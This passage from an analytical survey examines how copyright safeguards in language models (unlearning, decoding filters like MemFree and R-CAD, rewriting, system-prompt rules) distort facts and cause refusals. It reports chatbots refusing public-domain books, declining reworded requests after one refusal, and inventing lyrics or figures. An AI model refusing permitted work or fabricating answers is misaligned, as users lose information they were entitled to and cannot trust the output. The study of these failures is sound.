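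The damage also grows with the number of edits. With the five-change limit, accuracy on factual questions drawn from Wikidata fell by 1.3 points after 50 edits and by 15.3 points after 100. Perplexity rose from 16.6 to about 69 after 100 edits, though the rise varied greatly with the order of the edits. REVS lost only 0.8 points on the same questions after 100 edits, but it left 26.0% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% under the five-change limit. A single book can contain thousands of 20-token passages, so a developer would need a far more stable method to protect many works this way.

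Zhang, Shang and Li leave the weights alone and correct the model's internal activity while it writes. To decide where to intervene, they compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question:

signal = log P(token, model) − log P(token, reference)

In the paper's example, one model has memorized the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142" and the other has not. Both assign a high probability to the word "is", so its signal is near zero. Only the first assigns a high probability to the digits, so their signal is high. The method uses such positions to calibrate a detector, which triggers a correction during writing whenever its response passes a threshold. In the timber clause, the strongest signal would probably fall on "11.5%", the only part the engineer needs.

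On Pythia-6.9B, this reduced exact recitation from 89.3% to 7.0%, and perplexity rose by 50%. In a separate test on the smaller Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues checked how many of the original numbers the model still produced. At the stronger of two settings, the model fully reproduced 9.7% of the held-out memorized passages, and its output contained only about a third of the numbers in the original passages. Some loss of numbers is unavoidable when a model stops reciting, but a reader could not tell which of the new numbers were false.

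The researchers reduced the harm by requiring the detector to respond to two tokens in a row. On Qwen2.5-7B, which they had fine-tuned on school mathematics, accuracy on test problems the model could previously solve fell from 98.2% to 77.7% without this requirement. With it, accuracy was 94.0%, but the model still recited 84.8% of its memorized answers, compared with 53.8% without it. A technical figure often consists of several tokens, so the requirement might not protect it.

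The main measures of damage for CIR and the two 2026 methods do not separate rare facts from common ones. Hakimi and colleagues come closest with their Wikidata questions, but they report a single average. Sondej and Yang set a strict limit on the rise in general loss, but a model could lose rare facts and stay well within it. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text states such a fact, and unlearning makes each of those tokens 150 times less likely. The average loss would then rise by about 0.0005. From a starting loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.025%, a quarter of what the limit allows.

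## Experiments with prompts and filters that block copying

Prompts and filters don't change a model's weights, so an error that appears only when one is switched on is a failure to recall something the model has learned. One copyright filter, MemFree, can cause fabrication unusually directly. Researchers have tested it on protected articles and similar unprotected ones, so the drops in accuracy can be compared.

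### How MemFree can replace a correct figure

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced MemFree in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. MemFree is a filter that checks, before the model adds a token, whether that token would complete a sequence of n tokens on a blocklist. If it would, the model takes its next choice, which must pass the same check. The blocklist is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but sometimes matches one that isn't stored.

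Suppose the timber clause is on the blocklist, n is 6, and each word or figure counts as one token. The engineer asks for the limit, and the model begins, "At gluing, a single board shall not exceed". It gives "11.5%" a probability of 80% and "12%" a probability of 12%. But "single board shall not exceed 11.5%" is a run of six tokens from the clause, so the filter rejects "11.5%". The model then writes "12%", which passes. The engineer gets a definite, fluent and false answer, with no sign that a filter changed the figure.

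This happens only under certain conditions:

- The clause has to be on the blocklist. Ippolito and colleagues stored only ten-token sequences that appeared at least ten times in the training data, so a clause that appeared once would have escaped. A list that a publisher supplied would probably include it.
- The model has to repeat the source's words right up to the figure. "The limit is 11.5%" passes. The filter also counts words in the prompt, so a question that quotes the clause as far as "exceed" can trigger it at the first word of the answer.
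- The figure has to complete the match. If the model recites the clause from the beginning, the filter first intervenes at the sixth word, "single". The model might write "any one board" instead, and the changed word breaks up the sequence that would have ended in "11.5%".
- The next choice has to be another figure. This is likely after "shall not exceed", since the model can't go back and rephrase what it has already written.

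If a model keeps returning to the original wording, the filter forces a change at every nth token. A four-token figure then has a 4 in n chance of containing a forced change, which is 67% for n = 6, 40% for n = 10 and 17% for n = 24.

Most of the changes that Ippolito and colleagues show are harmless, such as a synonym, a plural or a misspelling like "Wildife", but some are not. In a numbered list, the model wrote 304 instead of 303. In another example, it was continuing a court opinion that quoted a Pennsylvania statute on when a parent's rights "may be terminated". The filter blocked "may", and the model wrote that the rights "are not terminated".

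The researchers also checked how many of the correct answers in standard tests contained a blocked sequence. The share was about 1% or less in three sets of short questions, 89% in summaries of US bills, and 92% in summaries of medical papers. Many of these matches were probably false alarms, since the Bloom filter wrongly reported a match for about 1% of sequences. At that rate, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of at least one unnecessary rejection, whether or not the subject is protected. A long technical explanation is therefore much more likely to be affected than a one-line answer.

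### A test with protected and other news articles

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared MemFree with seven other methods in a benchmark called CoTaEval. The researchers put 1,000 CNN articles on a blocklist and left other CNN articles from the same collection off it, so the second group was "unprotected" only in the sense that the blocklist did not cover it. They then asked 500 factual questions about each group and scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap.

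The main tests used Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which were a generation old by the end of 2024. In one setting, the prompt included the article, as it does when a chatbot retrieves a web page. In the other, which is the only one that tests factual recall, the researchers trained the 7B model on the whole collection three times, and it answered from its weights.

The methods worked as follows:

- The system prompt, borrowed from Microsoft's Bing Chat, told the model not to violate copyrights for books, news articles or song lyrics.
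- Top-k perturbation added random noise to the scores of the 50 likeliest tokens.
- MemFree blocked sequences of six tokens, or four to five words.
- Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, looked up a matching blocklisted passage and lowered the score of tokens that the passage made more likely.
- Of the four unlearning methods, three used suppression and one, preference optimization, used refusal training.

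Only the first three methods applied with retrieved articles. The drops and differences in both tables are calculated from the published scores, and a negative drop means the score rose.

| Model and method | F1, blocklisted | F1, other | Drop, blocklisted | Drop, other | Difference between drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no safeguard | 53.9 | 55.8 | – | – | – |
| System prompt | 54.3 | 56.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
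| Top-k perturbation | 19.1 | 10.2 | 34.8 | 45.6 | −10.8 |
| MemFree | 47.3 | 53.9 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, no safeguard | 59.5 | 62.4 | – | – | – |
| System prompt | 59.4 | 61.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Top-k perturbation | 12.0 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 54.7 | −7.2 |
| MemFree | 51.4 | 60.1 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no safeguard | 62.9 | 64.5 | – | – | – |
| System prompt | 62.9 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
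| Top-k perturbation | 13.3 | 8.5 | 49.6 | 56.0 | −6.4 |
| MemFree | 55.9 | 61.8 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

Wei and colleagues tested all eight methods on Llama 2 7B using memorized articles. The win rate is the chance that a method's output resembles the original less than another randomly chosen method's output does.

| Method | Win rate against copying | F1, blocklisted | F1, other | Drop, blocklisted | Drop, other | Difference between drops |
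|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | – | – | – |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 | −0.5 |
| Top-k perturbation | 28.9% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 37.2 | 38.8 | −1.6 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 14.8 | −1.2 |
| Unlearning: gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 23.6 | 24.4 | −0.8 |
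| Unlearning: KL minimization | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 23.6 | 24.7 | −1.1 |
| Unlearning: preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 12.2 | 15.9 | −3.7 |

### How firm the MemFree difference is

With retrieved articles, MemFree reduced accuracy much more on blocklisted articles than on others in all three models. Wei and colleagues report an interval of about ±3 points around each of these scores. For the 7B model, the intervals for blocklisted articles are 51.0 to 56.8 without the filter and 44.5 to 50.1 with it. Because these intervals don't overlap, the drop is unlikely to be noise, though the 1.9-point drop on other articles could easily be noise.

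The difference between drops is less certain, because it combines four scores. If their errors were independent, its interval would be about ±5.7 points for the 7B model and ±5.8 for the 70B model. The 7B difference of 4.7 would then be compatible with zero, and the 70B difference of 5.8 would be borderline. These intervals are probably too wide, because the models answered the same questions with and without the filter, so much of the error should cancel. Calculating the true interval would require the results for each question. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions.

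The two groups of articles weren't perfectly matched either. For the blocklist, Wei and colleagues chose the articles that Llama 2 could predict most easily. Top-k perturbation doesn't use the blocklist, so it should harm both groups equally. Yet when the 7B model was given retrieved articles, its score fell 10.8 points more on questions about articles outside the blocklist. Those questions may be more sensitive to general damage. If so, the mismatch would make MemFree's extra harm on blocklisted articles look smaller than it is, and could not explain why that extra harm appears.

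When the model answered from memory, the difference was only 1.6 points, with an interval of about ±3.0 on the same assumption, so the result is inconclusive. The evidence that MemFree specifically harms facts from protected text therefore comes mainly from tests in which the model was given the article. A chatbot that retrieves the timber standard could misstate the limit because of such a filter, but the engineer's question with web search off is closer to the tests of answering from memory.

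In one published example of such errors, Llama 2 7B continued a report about a tropical storm with a retrieved article as context. Without the filter, it correctly wrote that the storm could bring 10 inches of rain to Belize and that forecasters expected up to 16 named storms. With MemFree, it wrote 15 inches and 15 storms, figures that the article gives for other things. "Category 3" hurricanes became "Category 2", and the "2008" season became "200". The filter also affected a simple arithmetic question in a general test, where the model wrote "$12,00" instead of "$12,000". The AI judge lowered that answer's score only from 10 to 9. A figure like this can be six tokens long by itself, so the filter can alter even a short answer.

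The harm depends heavily on the length of the blocked sequences. Wei and colleagues repeated the retrieved-article test on the 7B model with longer ones:

| Length of blocked sequence | Win rate against copying | Drop, blocklisted | Drop, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24.2% | – | – |
| 6 tokens | 63.0% | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 tokens | 48.4% | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 24 tokens | 43.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 24 tokens, the filter still reduced copying without measurable harm. The timber clause is about 22 tokens long, so it could trigger the filter only as part of a longer quotation. Cooper's minimum evidence of memorization is longer still, at 50 tokens. A developer who wanted to prevent only substantial copying would have little reason to block six-token sequences. However, the answers in this test were short, and a longer answer that quotes several clauses could still trigger a 24-token filter.

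None of these results concern rare facts. Wei and colleagues kept the 500 questions about each group that their trained model answered best without the article, which tends to leave out facts that a model barely retains. Many of the facts were also in the news at the time, so other websites probably repeated them. On book summaries, where the prompt included the chapter, MemFree changed the scores of both Llama 2 models by less than one point. However, a summary can score well without stating any exact figure.

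### Harm that the difference does not capture

The system prompt barely changed scores on questions about retrieved articles. On questions about memorized articles, scores fell by 7.1 points for the blocklisted group and 7.6 for the other, and both drops are well outside the reported intervals. The prompt probably harmed both groups because it mentions news articles in general, and both groups consist of news articles. The model's score on MMLU fell by only 1.3 points. The model may have learned to refuse or hedge on anything that looked like a request for news, although Wei and colleagues do not report how many questions it refused.

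A prompt that forbids quoting from standards could harm answers about the timber standard and a freely available government standard by similar amounts, and comparing the two drops would miss that harm. Measuring it would require a third group of questions, on subjects that the prompt does not mention.

The unlearning methods also lowered scores in both groups by 12 to 25 points. After gradient difference and KL minimization, the models scored below 18% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they had probably lost both particular facts and the ability to answer properly.

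R-CAD's zeros are misleading. The method calculates each token's score as follows:

new score = (1 + α) × score without the passage − α × score with the passage

Suppose "11.5%" scores 4 without the timber clause and 9 with it, while "12%" scores 3 without it and 2 with it. With α = 3, the setting Wei and colleagues chose, "11.5%" gets (4 × 4) − (3 × 9) = −11 and "12%" gets (4 × 3) − (3 × 2) = 6. The method most heavily penalizes the words that the passage makes more likely, including those that state its facts.

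R-CAD had no effect in the question test because the questions were not similar enough to any blocklisted passage to trigger it. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right passage for every question, F1 fell from 40.5 to 5.7, and it was still only 14.9 at α = 1. Among the methods tested on memorized articles, only top-k perturbation scored lower. Whether a user would see this drop depends on how readily the system matches questions to protected documents. A question that names a standard and repeats half of a clause is likely to be matched.

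### Rewriting the answer instead of blocking words

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which edits the model's finished answer instead of forcing its next word. The system searches the answer for quotations from a blocklist. If a quotation exceeds a set length, a second model receives the answer with a list of the offending quotations and rewrites it. The system repeats this until no long quotation remains, and it can refuse to answer if the rewriting fails.

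The timber clause has 86 characters, so BloomScrub would rewrite it at a limit of 50 characters but not at 100. The rewriter can reword the text around "11.5%" and doesn't need to change the figure. But it works from the draft without checking the source, so it could still turn "any single board" into "the boards" or "shall" into "should". BloomScrub is therefore less likely than MemFree to cause fabrication, but it could cause paraphrase errors.

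Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of news articles and tested its answers to factual questions and its continuations of the articles. An AI judge scored the continuations from 1 to 5 for how much of the original information they contained and how well they avoided false or added details. Higher is better in every column.

| Collection and method | F1 on questions | Original information | Freedom from hallucination |
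|---|---|---|---|
| CNN articles, no safeguard | 27.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| MemFree | 25.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| R-CAD | 27.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| BloomScrub | 27.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *New York Times* articles, no safeguard | 47.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| MemFree | 45.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| R-CAD | 47.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| BloomScrub | 47.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

BloomScrub barely affected the question scores, but short factual answers seldom contain a 50-character quotation, so it probably rewrote few of them. The continuations triggered it more often, and their scores fell. Some of that drop may reflect less copying, because the judge compared each continuation with the original article. The experiment also didn't test articles outside the blocklist, so it can't show whether scores dropped more for blocklisted articles than for others.

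At the 50-character limit, 5.6% of the rewritten CNN continuations and 10.9% of those from the *Times* still contained a long quotation. With refusal switched on, the system would withhold these continuations. An unusually large share of the remaining quotations contained long names that nobody can sensibly reword, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". The full title of a test method or standard would present the same problem, so refusals could be most common in answers that depend on exact wording.

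### Combining models and suppressing features

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, by Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, introduces CP-Fuse, a method that needs no blocklist during generation. It combines two models trained on separate sets of protected works and favours tokens that are likely under both. If only one model has memorized a passage, the other makes the combined output less likely to reproduce it.

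The same mechanism could suppress a fact that appears in only one document. Suppose the model trained on the timber standard gives the correct figure, "11.5%", a probability of 90% and the wrong figure, "12%", a probability of 5%, while the other model gives them 2% and 40%. A simple version of the method multiplies the two models' probabilities, which gives 0.018 for the correct figure and 0.020 for the wrong one. If both models had also read a trade article with the correct figure, it would score much higher than the wrong one. This matches the long-tail prediction. But the tests of CP-Fuse focused on the quality of its text and code, so they would not show whether it loses facts found in only one document.

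In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) suppress features in the model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates this activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They score each feature by estimating how often it responds more strongly to a protected text than to a general one. During writing, they set any of the 1,000 highest-scoring features to zero whenever it becomes strongly active.

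The SCOPE experiments used CoTaEval's news questions and models newer than Llama 2, and included new runs of MemFree and R-CAD for comparison. The differences below are again calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: drops (blocklisted, other) | Difference | Llama 3 8B: drops (blocklisted, other) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | 5.0, 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.8, 2.3 | 3.5 |
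| R-CAD | 2.4, 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1 |
| SCOPE | 1.5, 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.1, 0.4 | −0.3 |

MemFree's difference is close to what Wei and colleagues found, though the questions came from the same benchmark and the newer paper gives no intervals. SCOPE did less damage than MemFree and reduced copying more. Scores without a safeguard were around 60, close to those in the earlier tests with retrieved articles, so these results probably also reflect reading more than recall.

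SCOPE's features may have little to do with copyright. The researchers found them by comparing news articles with exam questions, which also differ in style and subject. They argue that the features are specific to protected text, because accuracy on other news articles hardly changed. But when they doubled the number of features to 2,000 in a test on book summaries, scores fell by 5.3 points for protected books and by 7.0 for others. Features chosen from technical standards might likewise respond to phrases such as "shall not exceed" in both protected and free standards.

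### What the CopyShield comparison adds

In *CopyShield*, the 2026 comparison that used five famous novels, Alshehyari and colleagues also tested a subtraction filter. They trained a small model on only the novels, multiplied its token scores by 2 or 8, and subtracted the results from the main model's scores. The small model had learned both facts and sentences from the books, so the subtraction could lower the score of a correct answer as well as a copied one.

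On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the filter removed only about a quarter of the verbatim copying. On a scale from 1 to 5, answer quality fell from 1.38 to 1.25 at the weaker setting and 1.19 at the stronger one. Both drops are statistically significant, even though the starting score was already close to the minimum. Correctness fell from 1.39 to 1.28 and 1.22, but coherence fell by at least as much, so general damage to the writing may explain much of the loss.

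The detector that refuses requests before the model writes anything appeared to improve answers, with an average score of 1.51. The gain came entirely from coherence, which rose from 1.45 to 1.96, while correctness fell from 1.39 to 1.34. A fixed refusal is a coherent sentence, so an average that includes coherence can rise when a safeguard refuses to answer. The detector also blocked 84% of open-ended questions about the plots, compared with 16% of short factual ones. It might therefore block an engineer's request for an explanation of the moisture rule but allow a request for the figure alone.

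## What deployed chatbots do when copyright stops an answer

Researchers can run an open model with and without a safeguard, but someone using a commercial chatbot sees only the finished answer and usually can't tell which safeguards affected it. However, companies publish some of their rules, and researchers have recorded what chatbots do when asked for copyrighted text. The chatbots sometimes refuse, sometimes invent a passage, and sometimes supply the real one. How often they do each varies greatly between models. In 2024, one model refused requests for public-domain books as often as requests for copyrighted ones.

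### The rules that companies publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbots. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, forbids Claude to give out even part of a song's lyrics, a poem, or a passage from a book or article. After one refusal, Claude must decline "narrower or reworded versions" of the request for the rest of the conversation and offer to describe or analyze the work instead. Song lyrics and poems from before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline if unsure.

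The rule does not mention technical standards, and the same prompt lets Claude discuss almost any topic factually, so an engineer who asks for the moisture limit should get it. But if the engineer first asks for the whole clause, Claude might treat the standard like a book and decline. A second request, for the figure alone, could then count as a narrower version of the first. If Claude described the clause instead, it could make a paraphrase error. The exemption for old works covers only lyrics and poems, so a literal reading would still bar Claude from reproducing a passage from an engineering handbook of 1900. The wording alone can't show how often Claude behaves in these ways.

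Anthropic's rules also differ between models. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has no rule about lyrics or passages. Both prompts mention an "ip_reminder", presumably about intellectual property, which Anthropic may add to a conversation when an automatic classifier detects a problem. Other instructions are not public. When the programmer Simon Willison questioned Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), its replies described further blocks of instructions for web search, citations and other features that are missing from the published page.

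OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first edition, from 2024, required the assistant to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The examples were requests for song lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. The second edition kept the rule among those that apply to the whole platform, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Because the rule is so general, the model has to judge whether a clause from a technical standard is more like a paywalled article or a plain fact.

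Some products also check the output. As of 2025, GitHub let users of Copilot, its coding assistant, block suggestions that matched public code. The filter compared about 150 characters of the suggestion and its surrounding code with public code. Google's Gemini API could cut an answer short and return "recitation" as the reason. This at least lets programmers see why the answer stopped, which they couldn't learn from a vague answer.

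### Why companies restrict quotation

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse developers of generative AI of infringing copyright, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Most concern training, but a growing number concern outputs. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on the books in their cases was fair use. One of them ruled this way partly because the authors had shown too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. That November, a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics. Developers therefore have good reason to control what their models output, even where courts allow the training.

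The Munich court also found that the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can easily extract it. (Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the cases they discuss.) If they are right, a safeguard that makes extraction harder could both prevent infringing answers and make courts less likely to find that the model contains a copy. That would give developers a reason to use broad safeguards, even ones that block some harmless answers.

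Lawsuits can also shape safeguards more directly. In a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its existing protections for lyrics and apply them to new models. The lyrics rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies that sign the voluntary July 2025 code of practice also commit to technical safeguards against infringing output.

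All of this pressure concerns reproduced expression, so it gives developers no reason to block a fact such as a moisture limit. It also gives them little reason to check whether a safeguard blocks one by accident.

### How chatbots answered requests for book passages

Mueller, Görge and colleagues (*LLMs and Memorization*, 2024) asked seven chat models for text from 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain popular books. Most of the prompts resembled ordinary requests, like those of a student writing an essay, and the researchers always requested as much text as possible. They counted any match longer than 160 characters as a potential infringement, a threshold from a German law on uploads to online platforms. The timber clause is about half that long, so a model could recite all of it and stay below the threshold.

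They also sorted at least 260 answers per model and group by hand. Each cell below shows the percentage for copyrighted books, then for public-domain books. "Real text" includes matches shorter than 160 characters.

| Model | Refusal | Real text | Invented text | Summary or other non-literal answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 / 19 | 13 / 71 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96 / 91 | 2 / 7 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
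| Llama 2 70B | 44 / 12 | 15 / 36 | 31 / 39 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0 / 0 | 6 / 17 | 62 / 52 | 24 / 30 | 8 / 1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0 / 0 | 16 / 32 | 61 / 34 | 8 / 16 | 5 / 17 |
| Luminous 70B | 36 / 33 | 1 / 4 | 33 / 36 | 6 / 6 | 25 / 21 |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 4 / 5 | 2 / 4 | 75 / 68 | 4 / 9 | 15 / 15 |

(The published shares for Vicuna and copyrighted books add up to only 90%.)

GPT-4 distinguished fairly well between the two groups of books, although it sometimes gave a correct publication date for an old book and still claimed the book was under copyright. GPT-3.5 refused nearly everything. More than half of its answers were refusals that did not mention copyright, so a user could not have known whether copyright was the reason. Luminous, a German model, often returned an empty answer for both groups.

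Invented text was most common in Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenGPT-X, which rarely or never refused. They probably had not memorized the passages and produced something plausible instead, as Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts for a model without any safeguard. Refusals may have stopped the two GPT models from doing the same. But GPT-4 also reproduced the real text of public-domain books far more often than any other model, so it would probably have invented less even without refusing. A comparison of seven models that differ so much in size can't show how much refusals and memorization each contributed.

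The researchers called an answer invented if it claimed to quote the book but didn't match its text. They did not check whether summaries were accurate, so the table does not cover paraphrase errors. Most answers received only one label, and those containing both real and invented text were labeled as real. In a smaller check that allowed several labels, about 40% of Llama 2's answers on public-domain books combined invented text with real text or a summary. Such a mixture is harder for a reader to recognize than a wholly invented passage.

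### A natural before-and-after comparison

Between June and November 2023, OpenAI released new versions of both GPT models. Mueller and colleagues tested the old and new versions and measured the average amount of text each one reproduced per book, counting only matches above the 160-character threshold:

| Version | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2,895 characters | 25,390 characters |
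| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 62 | 2,716 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3,324 | 23,199 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 775 | 33,034 |

GPT-3.5 reproduced 98% less copyrighted text, but also 89% less public-domain text. GPT-4 reproduced 77% less copyrighted text and 42% more public-domain text. Evidently, tightening a copyright safeguard can also greatly reduce how much public-domain text a model reproduces, but it doesn't have to.

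Both new versions reproduced about 2.3 characters of copyrighted text for every 100 characters of public-domain text. By that ratio they look equally selective, although one had lost most of its ability to quote public-domain works. The difference between the drops in copyrighted and public-domain reproduction has the same weakness. For GPT-3.5 it would be only nine percentage points, because both drops were so large.

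This is the closest these observations come to comparing a model before and after a safeguard was added. But OpenAI may have changed much else between the versions, and a model that no longer recites *Moby Dick* may still answer questions about it well.

### Refusals of text that anyone may copy

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, measured such unnecessary refusals more widely. They used 100 public-domain books, 100 public-domain poems and 50 copyrighted books. One type of prompt asked for the opening of a book or a whole poem, and the other gave the first 50 words without any request. The table averages the refusals across both types of prompt.

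| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 4% | 1.5% |

A text's copyright status did little to predict whether Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 1.5 Pro would refuse to reproduce it. Claude 3 Haiku refused public-domain and copyrighted books at the same rate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused some public-domain books and none of the copyrighted ones. In one published example, a Claude 3 model declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, because it would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material".

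GPT-3.5 refused only 3.5% of Liu and colleagues' requests for public-domain books, compared with 91% in the study by Mueller and colleagues. The two groups may have tested different versions of the model. Liu and colleagues also asked for at most 100 words of a book, while Mueller and colleagues asked for as much as possible. Liu and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I apologize", which would miss empty or evasive answers. A chatbot's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the date and exact wording of the requests.

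Refusal rates also become outdated quickly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), OpenAI's models refused more often than Anthropic's, nearly the reverse of the 2024 pattern, though the tests used different kinds of requests. Anthropic's new rule could change the rates again for requests to quote.

Unnecessary refusals are avoidable. Liu and colleagues built a safeguard that compares a prompt with stored protected works, checks online whether any matching work is still under copyright, and tells the model to refuse only requests for the text itself. The model should still answer questions about the work, such as who wrote it. With this safeguard, eight models refused between 79% and 100% of the prompts for copyrighted books, and a separate check found no additional refusals of public-domain text. Technical clauses would be a harder test, because asking for the moisture rule is nearly the same as asking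 for the sentence that states it.

### Song lyrics in four languages

Refusal and fabrication can also interact. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the lyrics of popular songs in English, French, Chinese and Korean. For three models that did not refuse consistently, they used GPT-4o to estimate what share of the lyrics given was invented. The refusal rates below are for prompts in English.

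| Lyrics | GPT-3.5: refused | GPT-3.5: invented | Gemini 2.0: refused | Gemini 2.0: invented | Llama 3 70B: refused | Llama 3 70B: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 22% | 16% | 23% | 0% | 27% |
| French | 64% | 25% | 0% | 41% | 48% | 76% |
| Chinese | 20% | 75% | 0% | 35% | 16% | 89% |
| Korean | 26% | 97% | 0% | 86% | 2% | 79% |

GPT-3.5 refused most often when asked for English lyrics, which it could partly recite, and least often when asked for Chinese and Korean lyrics, which it mostly invented. The refusal rate also depended on the prompt's language. GPT-3.5 refused 96% of requests for Chinese lyrics when prompted in French, compared with 20% when prompted in English.

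Chen and colleagues suggest that models fabricate more in some languages because they hallucinate more outside English and because copyright safeguards make this worse. The first reason may be enough to explain the difference, since Gemini 2.0 never refused a request for Korean lyrics and still invented 86% of what it wrote. Testing the second reason would require a comparison with the safeguard switched off, which was impossible for the commercial models.

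Claude 3.5 Haiku refused nearly every request, but when asked in Chinese for Korean lyrics, it refused only 28% of the time. Those answers overlapped with the real lyrics hardly more than its refusals in the other languages did, so Chen and colleagues infer that it was inventing text. The model probably didn't know most of the lyrics it had refused to give. If a chatbot cites copyright when an engineer asks about the timber standard, that is not evidence that it knows the limit.

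A refusal may also depend on the model recognizing the work. If a document appears only rarely in the training data, the model may not connect a question with it, and is then more likely to guess than to cite copyright. Little-read standards might therefore trigger fewer refusals than famous songs, although a cautious rule about anything that looks like a standard would increase refusals.

### When the user supplies the text

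Chatbots behave differently when the protected text is already in the prompt, as when a user pastes in a document or the system retrieves one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, gave six models excerpts of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. They asked the models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text, and sometimes included a notice that all rights were reserved.

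Most of the models seldom refused to extract, paraphrase or translate the text, and refused only slightly more often when asked to repeat it. Apart from GPT-4 Turbo, larger models were at most moderately more careful than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues regard this as a failure to respect copyright. An engineer with a licensed copy of the standard could probably have pasted in the relevant page and got an answer from most of these models.

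Software documentation is the only technical material in these studies, and Xu and colleagues used just five extracts of it. They scored paraphrases by their general similarity in meaning to the original, and such scores barely change when "must" becomes "may". The low refusal rates therefore don't show that the paraphrases preserved the documentation's rules.

### Why observation can't identify the cause

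A copyright safeguard could make a chatbot hedge about the moisture limit, but so could other instructions. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to give doses of children's over-the-counter medicines from memory if it can't look up the product's label, and to refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor instead. This rule is meant for safety, but it produces the same kind of hedging. Anthropic also asks Fable 5.1 to explain things in a high-level summary unless the user wants more, which could easily lead it to omit a condition such as "any single board".

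The reason a chatbot gives for refusing also doesn't establish why it refused. That reason is generated text like the rest of the answer and can be wrong, as the refusal of *A Tale of Two Cities* shows. Nor does a refusal show whether the fact is in the model's weights. Researchers have recovered protected text from production models, so safeguards often suppress text without erasing it, but the Korean lyrics suggest that chatbots sometimes refuse to provide text they haven't memorized.

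Outsiders can't undo a commercial model's training or switch off its hidden filters, but they can test the effect of Anthropic's published prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, the interface that programmers use. Anyone with access to Fable 5.1 through the API could therefore ask it the same technical questions with and without the copyright paragraph. The comparison might well find a difference, since a much shorter copyright prompt lowered scores on memorized news by about seven points in the experiments with Llama 2. It would test only that paragraph, however, because the model's training would be the same in both runs.

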